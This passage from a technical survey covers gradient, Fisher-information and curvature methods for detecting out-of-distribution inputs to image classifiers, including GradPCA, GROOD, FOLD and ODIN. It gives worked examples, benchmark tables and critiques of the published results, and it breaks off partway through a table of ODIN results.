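Here f is a single output, such as one logit. The kernel measures how much a small training step that raises f on x′ would also raise it on x. In a well-trained classifier, the kernel tends to be large for two inputs of the same class and small for inputs of different classes. Gradients within a class then point in similar directions, so if there are C classes, most gradients should lie near the subspace spanned by the C class averages.

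Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much of a gradient lies outside a small set of directions. They chose the directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds those in which a set of vectors varies most, using the gradients of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. With the best 10 directions, one per class, the part left outside (the residual) was still 62% of the gradient's length for ordinary test images. With 200 directions, the residual fell to 8% for those images but was 87% for images of house numbers.

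One direction per class was therefore far too few for these gradients, which covered the whole network. But 200 directions are still a tiny fraction of the network's 11 million dimensions, and the gradients from the house-number images lay mostly outside the space those directions span.

### GradPCA and GradOrth

GradPCA, from Seleznova and colleagues, scores the share of a gradient that lies in the class-average subspace. It needs one preparatory pass over the labelled training data:

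1. Compute the average gradient of each class, and subtract the overall average ḡ from each.
2. Build the C × C matrix of inner products between these centred averages. Its eigenvectors give the principal directions without the need for a matrix covering every pair of weights.
3. Keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variance.

For a test input with gradient g, the score is

s = ‖P(g − ḡ)‖ / ‖g − ḡ‖

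where P projects onto the stored directions. Low scores indicate OOD inputs. If the overall average is zero in the two-weight example, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6.

Seleznova and colleagues consider the ideal case, where in-distribution gradients have no component in some direction. They prove that any input whose gradient does have a component in that direction must be out-of-distribution, provided that the gradient changes continuously with the input. An out-of-distribution input can still have a gradient inside the subspace spanned by in-distribution gradients, so a gradient in that subspace doesn't prove that the input is in-distribution.

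In practice the subspace is an estimate, and the guarantee then requires

s² < 1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

where ε is the error in the estimated covariance matrix and λ is the smallest of the C main eigenvalues of the true one. If ε is a tenth of λ, s² must be below 0.78. If ε reaches a third of λ, the bound is zero and no input can qualify. The experiments measure how well the score ranks inputs, which is a separate matter from whether the guarantee applies.

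The method can use gradients from any layer, but by default it uses only the last layer's. Its output f is the average of the logits for the C classes. Each logit is the dot product of that class's weight vector and the encoding h, so the derivative of f with respect to any class's weight vector is h/C. The whole gradient is therefore C copies of h/C.

The copies cancel in the score, so default GradPCA measures how much of the centred encoding lies in the subspace of the class-average encodings. Elsewhere, Seleznova and colleagues describe the default output as the largest logit. The gradient would then have one copy of the encoding in the predicted class's position and zeros in the other positions. Either way, computing the score requires only a forward pass, as with GradNorm.

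This also affects how much storage the method needs, which Seleznova and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They estimate up to 78 MB for CIFAR-100 and 7.5 GB for ImageNet with a ResNetV2-50. Storage grows with the square of the number of classes, because both the number of vectors and the length of each are proportional to it. But with the average logit, ImageNet's 1,000 class-average encodings would give the same score and take only about 8 MB.

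Preparing the detector for ImageNet took 90 minutes on one GPU. It then processed 103 to 128 images a second, compared with about 460 to 475 for the energy method. It also requires class labels for the training data and works only with classifiers. Its central assumption, that ID and OOD gradients separate in this way, may not hold for every model.

GradOrth, by Behpour and colleagues, finds important directions in the training encodings instead of the gradients. Like GradNorm, it takes the last-layer gradient of a loss with a uniform target. It then projects that gradient onto those directions and uses the size of the result as the score. Seleznova and colleagues object that the important directions for encodings may not be the important ones for gradients.

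In the last layer, however, each row of the gradient is one logit's error times the encoding, so projecting the gradient amounts to projecting the encoding. GradOrth's score is the size of the error times the size of the projected encoding. GradOrth is therefore close to GradNorm with a filtered encoding, and neither needs a backward pass.

The ImageNet tests by Seleznova and colleagues included PCA and kernel PCA (a nonlinear version) on encodings. They used two networks, one pre-trained on a larger image collection and the other trained only on ImageNet. Each cell gives the average FPR95 and AUROC over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

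| Detector | Applied to | Pre-trained ResNetV2-101 | ResNetV2-50, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Logits | 77.8 / 67.6 | 56.6 / 83.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | Encoding | 67.2 / 73.0 | 75.9 / 61.3 |
| PCA | Encoding | 64.4 / 74.9 | 44.8 / 87.4 |
| Kernel PCA | Encoding | 56.1 / 78.8 | 60.1 / 78.7 |
| GradOrth | Last-layer gradient | 95.9 / 66.1 | 35.0 / 90.3 |
| GradPCA | Last-layer gradient | 66.2 / 82.1 | 36.6 / 90.2 |

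GradPCA had a higher AUROC than every encoding-based detector in the table on both networks. Its gradient is built from the encoding and adds no new information, so the higher AUROC probably comes from how GradPCA uses the encoding, such as taking class averages and scoring an angle.

GradOrth was among the best detectors on one network but failed almost completely on the other. Behpour and colleagues had released no code, so Seleznova and colleagues wrote their own version, which may partly explain the failure. On the network where GradOrth failed, DICE, a simpler detector that removes small weights from the last layer before computing energy, beat both gradient detectors with an FPR95 of 29.4%.

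On CIFAR-100 with a pre-trained ResNetV2-50, GradPCA had an FPR95 (lower is better) of 27.9%, against 30.1% for PCA on encodings and 32.8% for nearest neighbours. Kernel PCA is reported at 23.1%, but its rows in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results are almost identical, so at least one is probably a copying error.

The type of training also changed which kind of detector worked better. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 4.9% with a pre-trained network and 35.9% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Energy had an FPR95 of 49.4% with the pre-trained network and 31.0% with the other. The two networks also had different architectures, so pre-training may not account for the whole difference.

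### Projecting the whole network's gradient

The detector from Wu and colleagues uses gradients from every layer, so the argument about the last layer doesn't apply to it. It differentiates the energy score, which needs no label, with respect to all the weights. It then subtracts the average training gradient and divides each entry by its typical size on training data, a simple form of Fisher weighting. It projects the result onto stored directions, reducing it to 200 numbers for most of the CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 for ImageNet.

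These numbers serve as a new encoding, which a nearest-neighbour score can use directly. To compute confidence and energy scores, Wu and colleagues train a new linear classifier on the shortened gradients of labelled training images.

This procedure keeps the part of the gradient inside the subspace and discards the residual, even though the residual clearly separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Wu and colleagues say the residual takes too much computation to use as a score. But if the stored directions are perpendicular and have unit length, the residual's squared length is the gradient's squared length minus that of its projection. The detector already computes the projection, so the residual would take little extra computation.

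Finding and storing the directions takes the most time and memory. For the 18-layer network, computing 200 PCA directions took 14 hours on four GPUs, and storing them at four bytes per number would take about 9 GB. Class averages can be used instead and took about 20 seconds to compute, but the 1,000 averages for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet would need about 100 GB. Scoring one image on that network took 0.75 seconds, nearly all of it for the backward pass.

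Reducing the gradients with class averages takes less computation than using PCA directions, but on CIFAR-10 it worked worse than using no gradients. Nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 21.6% with 200 PCA directions, 39.1% with class averages, and 27.6% on ordinary encodings.

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues compared encodings with class-average gradients on four networks. They used nearest neighbours and ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large activations before computing energy. The table gives average FPR95 over the usual four OOD sets.

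| Network | Nearest neighbours: encoding | Nearest neighbours: gradient | ReAct: encoding | ReAct: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 86.5% | 65.3% | 50.1% | 45.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.9% | 70.0% | 43.5% | 40.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 60.4% | 56.3% | 33.3% | 23.8% |

Gradients do better than encodings in all eight comparisons, but several of the comparisons have problems. On ResNet-50, ReAct with gradients had an FPR95 of exactly 0% on Places but 45% on SUN, which also contains scenes. The other three networks had between 37% and 57% on Places. A difference in how the files were prepared could produce such a result, though Wu and colleagues treat it as a real difference in gradients. Without Places, gradients lose their advantage on ResNet-50, with an average of 30.7% compared with 29.8% for encodings.

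The ReAct comparison also changes both the representation and the classifier. The gradient version uses a newly trained linear classifier, while the encoding version keeps the network's original last layer. A fair control would train a new classifier on the encodings too, but Wu and colleagues don't report one.

Nearest neighbours avoids this problem because neither version trains a classifier. But on MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, the encoding version had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance, so a large gain over it means little. On ViT-B/16, the gain in AUROC was only 0.4 points.

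A cleaner test is the near-OOD one on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Running nearest neighbours on 200-dimensional gradients instead of encodings lowered FPR95 from 48.0% to 41.3% and raised AUROC from 90.5% to 91.5%. This suggests that gradients from the whole network help, but not much in this case.

Seleznova and colleagues found no such gain when they tested the class-average version with an energy score on ImageNet. On their ResNetV2-50, the class-average version had an FPR95 of 60.8%, worse than the 56.6% for the ordinary energy score.

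### Gradients relative to an artificial point

ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *GROOD*, take a gradient with respect to something outside the network. They place an artificial point among the encodings to represent OOD inputs, and measure how strongly each input would pull on it. The method has four steps:

1. Average the training encodings of each class to get one prototype per class. Build an OOD prototype q from synthetic examples made by mixing training data.
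2. Use the negative distances from an encoding h to all C + 1 prototypes as logits, and apply softmax.
3. Take the loss for any ordinary class and differentiate it with respect to q. The choice of class doesn't matter, because q appears only in the softmax denominator.
4. Score the input by the distance from its gradient to the nearest gradient of a training input. Higher scores are more unusual.

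The gradient in step 3 has a closed form:

G(h) = p_ood(h) × (h − q) / ‖h − q‖

The gradient's length is the probability assigned to the OOD prototype, and it points from that prototype to the encoding. Suppose the class prototypes are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the OOD prototype is (0, 0), and each training encoding equals its class prototype.

| Encoding | p_ood | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a typical training input | 0.018 | (0.018, 0) | 0 |
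| (1, 1), between the classes | 0.742 | (0.524, 0.524) | 0.73 |
| (20, 0), an overbright input | 0.018 | (0.018, 0) | about 0 |

GROOD flags the encoding between the classes but accepts the overbright one. Moving from (4, 0) to (20, 0) adds 16 to the distance from both the nearest class prototype and the OOD prototype, and softmax depends only on the difference between these distances. A nearest-neighbour method on the raw encodings would detect the distance of 16. The example is extreme because the points lie on one line, but it shows that turning an encoding into a gradient can lose information.

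GROOD's gradient can't add information to the encoding, since the formula needs only the encoding and the stored prototypes. GROOD therefore has the practical advantage of needing no backward pass, but it has to store a gradient as long as the encoding for every training image. For ImageNet with a ResNet-50, these gradients take up about 10 GB before compression. ElAraby and colleagues report that GROOD outperforms established detectors, particularly on ImageNet. Any such gain must come from reshaping the encodings in a way that suits nearest-neighbour comparison.

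### Using the gradient to switch features off

*Gradient Short-Circuit* starts from the observation that feature gradients around a familiar input point in consistent directions, while those around an unfamiliar input conflict. But the detector doesn't score this conflict. It uses the gradient to choose which activations to remove:

1. Run the forward pass and find the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the encoding.
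3. Set to zero the 5% of activations with the largest gradient entries, ignoring sign.
4. Estimate the new logits from the old ones and their gradients, to avoid a second forward pass.
5. Compute energy from the new logits.

The idea is that an OOD input's high logit often comes from a few activations, while a familiar input's comes from many. Suppose the weights for a class are (2, 1, 1, 1). The encodings (1, 1, 1, 2) and (3, 0, 0, 0) both give a logit of 6. Removing the first activation, which has the largest weight, reduces the logit to 4 for the first encoding and 0 for the second.

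In the convolutional networks, the method acts on the encoding just before the linear last layer. The gradient of a class's logit with respect to this encoding is that class's weight vector, so all inputs with the same predicted class have the same gradient. Their gradient directions therefore can't conflict, and the detector removes the same activations for all of them.

The method could therefore look up a stored list for each class instead of running a backward pass. The estimate in step 4 is also exact, because the last layer is linear. The method reportedly takes about twice as long as a plain confidence score, but most of the extra time is avoidable.

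On a DenseNet-101, *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports an average FPR95 of 7.9% for CIFAR-10 and 23.2% for CIFAR-100, compared with 26.6% and 68.5% for the energy score. These are large gains, but the paper elsewhere reports 25.8% for the same CIFAR-100 setting. The ImageNet results are even less reliable, because six competing detectors each have the same scores and standard deviations on MobileNetV2 as on ResNet-50, which is very unlikely for two different networks.

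DICE also improves on energy in the CIFAR tests, at 20.8% and 49.7%, even though it removes small weights and this method removes the activations with the largest weights. It is therefore hard to attribute the gains to the gradient's role in finding misleading features. Removing a random 5% of activations for each class would show how much the choice of activations matters.

### Gradients from earlier layers

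GradPCA can also use earlier layers, where the gradient contains more than the encoding. Seleznova and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with the pre-trained ResNetV2-50:

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradPCA, last layer | 20.2% | 96.0% |
| GradPCA, fourth block of layers | 10.4% | 98.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance on encodings | 8.4% | 98.4% |
| Nearest neighbours on encodings | 4.9% | 99.0% |

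Moving GradPCA to the fourth block halved its FPR95, but two older scores on the encoding still did better. A variant that applies PCA to a batch of individual gradients instead of class averages reached 3.0%, the lowest FPR95 in the test. Seleznova and colleagues think this variant may be impractical with many classes.

A layer's gradient combines backpropagated errors with the layer's input activations, so the improvement from the fourth block could come from either. Applying the same PCA score to the activations alone would separate the two explanations.

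## What do curvature and Fisher information add?

Training data determine some combinations of a network's weights precisely and leave others almost unconstrained. A weight that made no difference during training can still change the prediction for an unfamiliar input. One way to detect such inputs is therefore to check whether their predictions depend on weights that training left unconstrained. This check requires the curvature of the loss or the closely related Fisher information.

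### Weights that training leaves free

If a model has two weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the second pixel, x₂, was black (zero) in every training image, then training determines w₁ but provides no information about w₂. For the image (1, 0), w₂ does not affect the output. For (1, 3), raising w₂ by 1 raises the output by 3, so the output depends on a weight that the training data did not determine.

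The Laplace approximation turns this dependence into a score. It treats the weights as uncertain and gives them a bell-shaped distribution centred on their trained values. The distribution is narrow in directions where the training loss curves sharply, because moving the weights that way would soon spoil the fit, and wide where the loss is nearly flat. The variance of the output is then about

gᵀ H⁻¹ g

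Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, plus a constant on the diagonal that keeps the distribution from becoming infinitely wide. Suppose there are 99 training images, all equal to (1, 0), the loss is half the squared error, and the constant is 1. Then H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since g equals the image, the variance is 0.01 for (1, 0) and 9.01 for (1, 3).

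The Hessian of a ResNet-50 would take up about 2,500 terabytes. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by approximating the Fisher information matrix instead:

F = E[∇l ∇lᵀ]

Here l is the log-probability that the model gives to an outcome drawn from its own distribution. F can stand in for the Hessian because it also measures curvature. Strimmer Lab's *Local divergence* derives F as the Hessian of the KL divergence between the model's distributions before and after a small change δ in the weights, so the divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ.

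Matrix sketching finds the main directions of F without building the whole matrix. In its usual form, it multiplies the matrix by a small number of random vectors and recovers the directions from the results. Storing 100 directions for a ResNet-50 would take about 10 GB. If these directions are uᵢ, with curvatures λᵢ, and the constant in H is c, the variance becomes

(1/c) × [‖g‖² − Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) × (uᵢ·g)²]

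When the curvatures are much larger than c, the bracket is the squared length of the part of the gradient outside the stored directions. Wu and colleagues discarded this part, which is the residual from the previous section, but the Laplace approximation gives a reason to use it as a score.

Sharma and colleagues tested their detector on both regression and classification. They report that it detects OOD inputs at least as well as existing methods, with less computation. Their comparison is from early 2021, before GradNorm was published and before nearest neighbours on deep encodings became a standard baseline.

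### A norm that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights

The size of an ordinary gradient depends partly on how weights are scaled across layers, which is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. But the first layer's gradients become ten times smaller, and the gradients of the next layer's weights become ten times larger. A gradient norm over the whole network may therefore rank inputs differently after the rescaling.

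The Fisher-weighted norm removes this dependence:

s = gᵀ F⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the input's log-likelihood. If rescaling a weight makes its gradient ten times larger, it makes the matching diagonal entry of F a hundred times larger, and the two changes cancel. The changes in g and F also cancel under any other smooth, invertible reparameterization of the weights.

Suppose a model's gradients are typically about 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, so F has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal. Assume the other entries are zero.

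| Gradient of the input | Squared L2 norm | Fisher-weighted norm |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 2 |
| (8, 1) | 65 | 100.64 |

The second gradient has a smaller plain norm, even though its second entry is ten times the usual size. That entry makes its Fisher-weighted norm large.

This norm also measures how much a change in the weights could improve the network's fit to the input with little effect on its other predictions. A small change δ in the weights raises the input's log-likelihood by about gᵀδ and changes the model's distribution by about ½ δᵀFδ. The first quantity minus the second is largest at δ = F⁻¹g, where it equals ½ gᵀF⁻¹g. BatchGrad adds the gradients of training images for a similar purpose, but a gradient alone can't measure how much a weight change alters the model's distribution.

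### Fisher-weighted scores in generative models

A generative model learns a probability distribution over the data, so it provides a log-likelihood without labels. But the likelihood itself is a poor detector of unusual inputs. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* reproduces a known failure in which models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

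One possible cause is that the likelihood depends on the file format. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changed their log-likelihoods by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. In an earlier study, the average log-likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers was only 1.07 bits per dimension. The conversion adds a term to the log-likelihood that depends on the image but not on the weights, so it doesn't change the gradient with respect to the weights.

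The exact Fisher-weighted norm is out of reach for these models. The paper's version of Glow, a generative model with an exact likelihood, has about 44 million weights, and its Fisher matrix would need 7,700 terabytes. In samples from two layers, the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others on average. The paper therefore treats F within each layer as a multiple of the identity matrix, which leads to a simple detector:

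1. Compute the squared L2 norm of the gradient separately for each layer.
2. Take the logarithm, and fit a normal distribution to each layer's values on held-out ordinary data.
3. Score an input by its negative log-density under these distributions, added up over the layers.

An input gets a high score if its gradients are unusually large or small. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the score, but the score lacks the full invariance of the exact norm. The approximation is crude. A five-to-one ratio doesn't make the off-diagonal entries negligible when a row has thousands of them, and a multiple of the identity requires all the diagonal entries in a layer to be equal. In practice, the detector is closer to Lee and AlRegib's separate layer norms than to gᵀF⁻¹g.

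The paper compares it with the typicality test, which flags log-likelihoods that are too high or too low. Both detectors scored single images, with each of five image collections serving in turn as the training data and the other four as OOD data. Averaging the published AUROCs over the 20 pairings gives:

| Generative model | Layer-wise gradient norms | Typicality test | Pairings where gradients did better |
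|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 85.2% | 72.6% | 17 of 20 |
| Diffusion model | 72.6% | 70.4% | 10 of 20 |

The gain on Glow is large, but the averages include some failures. For a Glow model trained on a small-image version of ImageNet, the AUROC on photographs of faces was 30%, so faces usually scored as more ordinary than ImageNet's own test images. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers was 56%, compared with 90% for the typicality test. The diffusion scores used only one step of the likelihood calculation, because the full calculation takes about a minute per image.

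Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, applied the same layer-wise score to Glow models whose training had been stopped early. They report that these models mostly matched or outperformed fully trained ones. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that training brings the model to a point where familiar inputs have small gradients. The statistical theory behind the Fisher-weighted norm also assumes that the weights have reached their maximum-likelihood values, which isn't true of a half-trained model.

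Montazeran and Köthe suggest that the outcome depends on the training data. With complex images, the gap between the gradient norms of ID and OOD inputs is wide enough to tell them apart early in training, and it keeps growing. With simple images such as house numbers, the gap shrinks late in training and the two groups begin to overlap.

### The Fisher information of a single input

In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) use Fisher information to measure how sensitive a classifier's prediction is to small changes in its weights. They compute the trace of the Fisher information matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) for each input and find that it tends to be higher for out-of-distribution inputs.

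For the last layer, the trace has a simple form. The gradient of log pᵧ for a label y is the vector eᵧ − p times the encoding h, where eᵧ is 1 for class y and 0 for the others. Its squared L2 norm is ‖h‖² × ‖eᵧ − p‖². Averaging over the labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities, gives

tr F(x) = ‖h‖² × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Igoe and colleagues had already tested this score, describing it as the average squared L2 norm weighted by the model's probabilities. On their small datasets, it did slightly worse than the output term alone. As with ExGrad, the two factors can work against each other. Nguyen and colleagues also discuss the limits of multiplying the two signals, and their final method adds them.

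Unlike the Laplace approximation, the trace counts every weight direction equally, so it can't distinguish directions that the training data constrained from those left unconstrained.

### Does curvature rise with unfamiliarity?

Curvature detectors rely on the assumption that the loss is flatter around familiar inputs than around unfamiliar ones. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* by estimating the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction, and its trace, which adds up the curvature over all directions. They didn't need to build the full matrix, because multiplying the Hessian H by a vector v requires only the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Averaging vᵀHv over suitable random vectors estimates the trace.

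The largest eigenvalue was lowest for ID images in every case:

| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset) | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet-1K | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The far-OOD figure for ImageNet-200 seems to leave out iNaturalist. Including it gives an average of 1,627, which doesn't change the pattern.

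The difference between ID and OOD is clear, but the rise from near-OOD to far-OOD is less convincing. On CIFAR-100, the rise in the eigenvalue comes mostly from pictures of digits. The eigenvalue was 4,766 for house numbers, but 937 for Textures and 845 for Places365, not far above the 769 for Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD set. The trace hardly rose, from 25,447 for near-OOD to 26,034 for far-OOD. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues had sorted the near and far sets by how hard they were for existing detectors to detect, so a score that behaves like those detectors should rise from near to far anyway.

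Lower confidence could also explain much of the difference. The curvature of the softmax loss with respect to the logits is almost zero when a prediction is nearly certain and larger when it is less certain. Comparing ID and OOD images with equal confidence would show whether curvature adds any information beyond confidence.

### FOLD

Park and colleagues' detector, FOLD, replaces the Hessian over all the weights with a much smaller one over the encoding. Its loss is L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the energy score with its sign reversed, so it needs no label. The score is the trace of this feature Hessian, and a higher value indicates a more unusual input. The trace reduces to a short formula:

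1. The derivative of L with respect to the logit zₖ is the probability pₖ.
2. Differentiating again gives pₖ(1 − pₖ) for the same logit and −pₖpⱼ for two different logits.
3. Each logit is wₖ·h plus a constant, where wₖ is the class's weight vector. The curvature with respect to h is therefore Σₖ pₖwₖwₖᵀ − mmᵀ, where m = Σₖ pₖwₖ.
4. The trace of wwᵀ is |w|², so

tr = Σₖ pₖ|wₖ|² − |Σₖ pₖwₖ|²

If the last layer's weights form an identity matrix, this becomes Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), the same form as ExGrad's output term. The sum is 0.185 for the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.62 for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The formula needs only a forward pass and the stored weights, so FOLD computes no derivatives.

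With real weights, the trace measures how far apart the weight vectors of the plausible classes are. Suppose the vectors are (4, 0) for beagle, (4, 1) for terrier and (0, 4) for truck. The trace is 0.25 for a prediction split evenly between beagle and terrier and 8 for one split evenly between beagle and truck, although confidence is 0.5 in both cases. FOLD can therefore rate doubt between two dog breeds as less unusual than doubt between a dog and a truck.

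A large encoding still causes trouble, because it makes the softmax nearly certain and pushes the trace towards zero. FOLD reduces this effect with partial normalisation, which divides the encoding by a power of its own length:

h̃ = h / ‖h‖^α

With α = 0, the encoding keeps its full length, and with α = 1, every encoding has length 1. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the scores are:

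| Image | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| (20, 10), overbright | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| (2, 0), tied logits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full normalisation stops the overbright image from looking more ordinary than (2, 1), but it doesn't flag the image as unusual, because the two encodings point in the same direction.

Park and colleagues prove that the average trace is larger for OOD inputs in a simplified two-class model. The proof in effect assumes that OOD inputs lie, on average, no further from the decision boundary than ID inputs, which an overbright image would violate. They present the theorem as intuition, not as a guarantee for deep networks. Contrary to the expected pattern, they also found that the feature Hessian's trace on CIFAR-100 was higher for near-OOD images (2.6 times the ID value) than for far-OOD images (2.3 times).

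### How FOLD compares with nearest neighbours

Park and colleagues tested FOLD on four benchmarks with the data splits from Zhang and colleagues. AutoFOLD is a version of FOLD that chooses α without OOD images. The first four columns of numbers give AUROC averaged over the OOD sets, and the last two give averages over the four benchmarks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | AUROC | FPR95 |
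|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.83% | 78.60% | 87.41% | 81.55% | 84.35% | 48.73% |
| Energy | 90.00% | 80.15% | 87.51% | 84.03% | 85.42% | 49.99% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.19% | 81.66% | 88.52% | 82.55% | 86.23% | 43.24% |
| ReAct | 89.31% | 80.52% | 88.13% | 87.15% | 86.28% | 47.65% |
| FOLD | 92.46% | 81.94% | 88.65% | 85.74% | 87.20% | 42.42% |
| AutoFOLD | 92.46% | 79.76% | 88.37% | 84.38% | 86.24% | 43.67% |

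FOLD's lead over nearest neighbours is 3.2 points on ImageNet-1K but less than 0.3 points on the other three benchmarks. On ImageNet-1K, FOLD had a higher AUROC than nearest neighbours for OOD images from SSB-hard (74% against 63%) but a lower one for those from Textures (90% against 97%). The gains reported in the paper's abstract, 1.63 points of AUROC and 2.30 of FPR95, are for FOLD combined with ReAct.

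FOLD takes about as long as a forward pass and needs almost no preparation, whereas nearest neighbours has to store and search the training encodings.

Park and colleagues chose a separate value of FOLD's α for each training dataset, although the paper calls α "fixed". They tried ten values and kept the one with the best AUROC on a set of OOD validation images. These images came from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones, and the tests include other images from both collections. This is the benchmark's standard procedure, which other detectors with adjustable settings typically follow, but it tunes α using information that a user may not have.

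AutoFOLD creates artificial OOD examples instead. It removes the correct class from the prediction for an ordinary image by setting that class's logit to minus infinity. The probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) then become (0, 0.5, 0.5), and with identity weights the score rises from 0.185 to 0.5. AutoFOLD keeps the α that best separates the original examples from the altered ones. Its average AUROC of 86.24% is practically the same as that of nearest neighbours.

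Most of the loss comes from CIFAR-100, where AutoFOLD's AUROC against CIFAR-10 images was 71%, compared with 78% for the tuned version. A likely reason is that the artificial examples are made by removing a logit, which doesn't change the encoding. Their encodings are exactly as long as those of ordinary images, so they can't show how useful that length is for recognising real OOD images. The loss was much smaller on four other ImageNet networks, where AutoFOLD averaged 86.85% and FOLD 86.99%, both slightly above the best competing detector's 86.33%.

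### How much of the gain comes from curvature?

Park and colleagues also applied the same normalisation to ordinary confidence, so we can separate the effect of the normalisation from that of the curvature score. The table gives average AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, none | CIFAR-10, full | ImageNet-200, none | ImageNet-200, partial | ImageNet-200, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.83% | 92.01% | 87.41% | 88.31% | 87.65% |
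| FOLD | 89.72% | 92.46% | 87.81% | 88.65% | 62.23% |

Without normalisation, FOLD is slightly worse than confidence on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on ImageNet-200. With the best normalisation for each method, FOLD leads by less than half a point, and confidence has the lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10 (27.8% against 29.4%). Most of FOLD's improvement over ordinary confidence on these two benchmarks therefore comes from adjusting the length of the encoding, which doesn't require curvature.

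The class weight vectors seem to help when there are many classes. Replacing the feature Hessian with the Hessian over the logits, whose trace is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but lowered AUROC by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100, 2.3 on ImageNet-200 and 1.6 on ImageNet-1K. This fits the example with the beagle and the truck, since a larger set of classes usually contains more classes that are easy to confuse.

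## Can input gradients and saliency maps expose an unfamiliar input?

Many of the scores in the previous sections need only the encoding and the last layer's weights. To compute the input gradient, the backward pass has to go through every layer to reach the pixels, so two images with the same encoding can have different input gradients. Some detectors move the pixels slightly along this gradient and measure how the output changes. Others treat gradients as an explanation of the prediction and check whether the explanation looks normal.

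### ODIN: a small step towards higher confidence

The best-known detector of the first kind is ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built by adding two steps to ordinary confidence:

1. Divide the logits by a temperature T before softmax, so that pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).
2. Change every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the largest probability, and run the network again:

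x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

The score is the largest probability for the changed image x̃, still at temperature T. Higher scores indicate more ordinary inputs.

Raising the temperature reduces how much a close second choice lowers the confidence score. Suppose a dog photograph has logits of 8 for dog, 7 for cat and 0 for truck, and an unfamiliar image has logits of 8, 5 and 5. At T = 1, the dog photograph gets a confidence of 0.73 and the unfamiliar image gets 0.91. At a very high temperature, the score depends only on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That gap is 4.5 for the dog photograph and 3 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog photograph now correctly scores higher. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where a dog image's cat logit was close to its dog logit but its vehicle logits were far lower.

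To first order, the second step raises the log of the score by ε‖∇ₓ log p_max‖₁, the step size times the L1 norm of the input gradient. Suppose two images both score 0.60 and have gradient norms of 50 and 20. A step of 0.002 raises their scores to about 0.66 and 0.62. The step therefore helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones if the familiar ones have larger gradients, and Liang and colleagues report that they usually do when the scores are equal.

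A high temperature also helps the step. In the two-pixel network at T = 1, the input gradient of log p_max is (0, 0.24) for the image (2, 1). For the overbright image (20, 10), the second entry is only a few billionths because confidence is already almost 1. At T = 1,000, the second entry is about 0.001 for both images.

On a DenseNet, ODIN improved FPR95 by widely varying amounts:

| Training data | OOD data | Confidence | ODIN |
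|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.8% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

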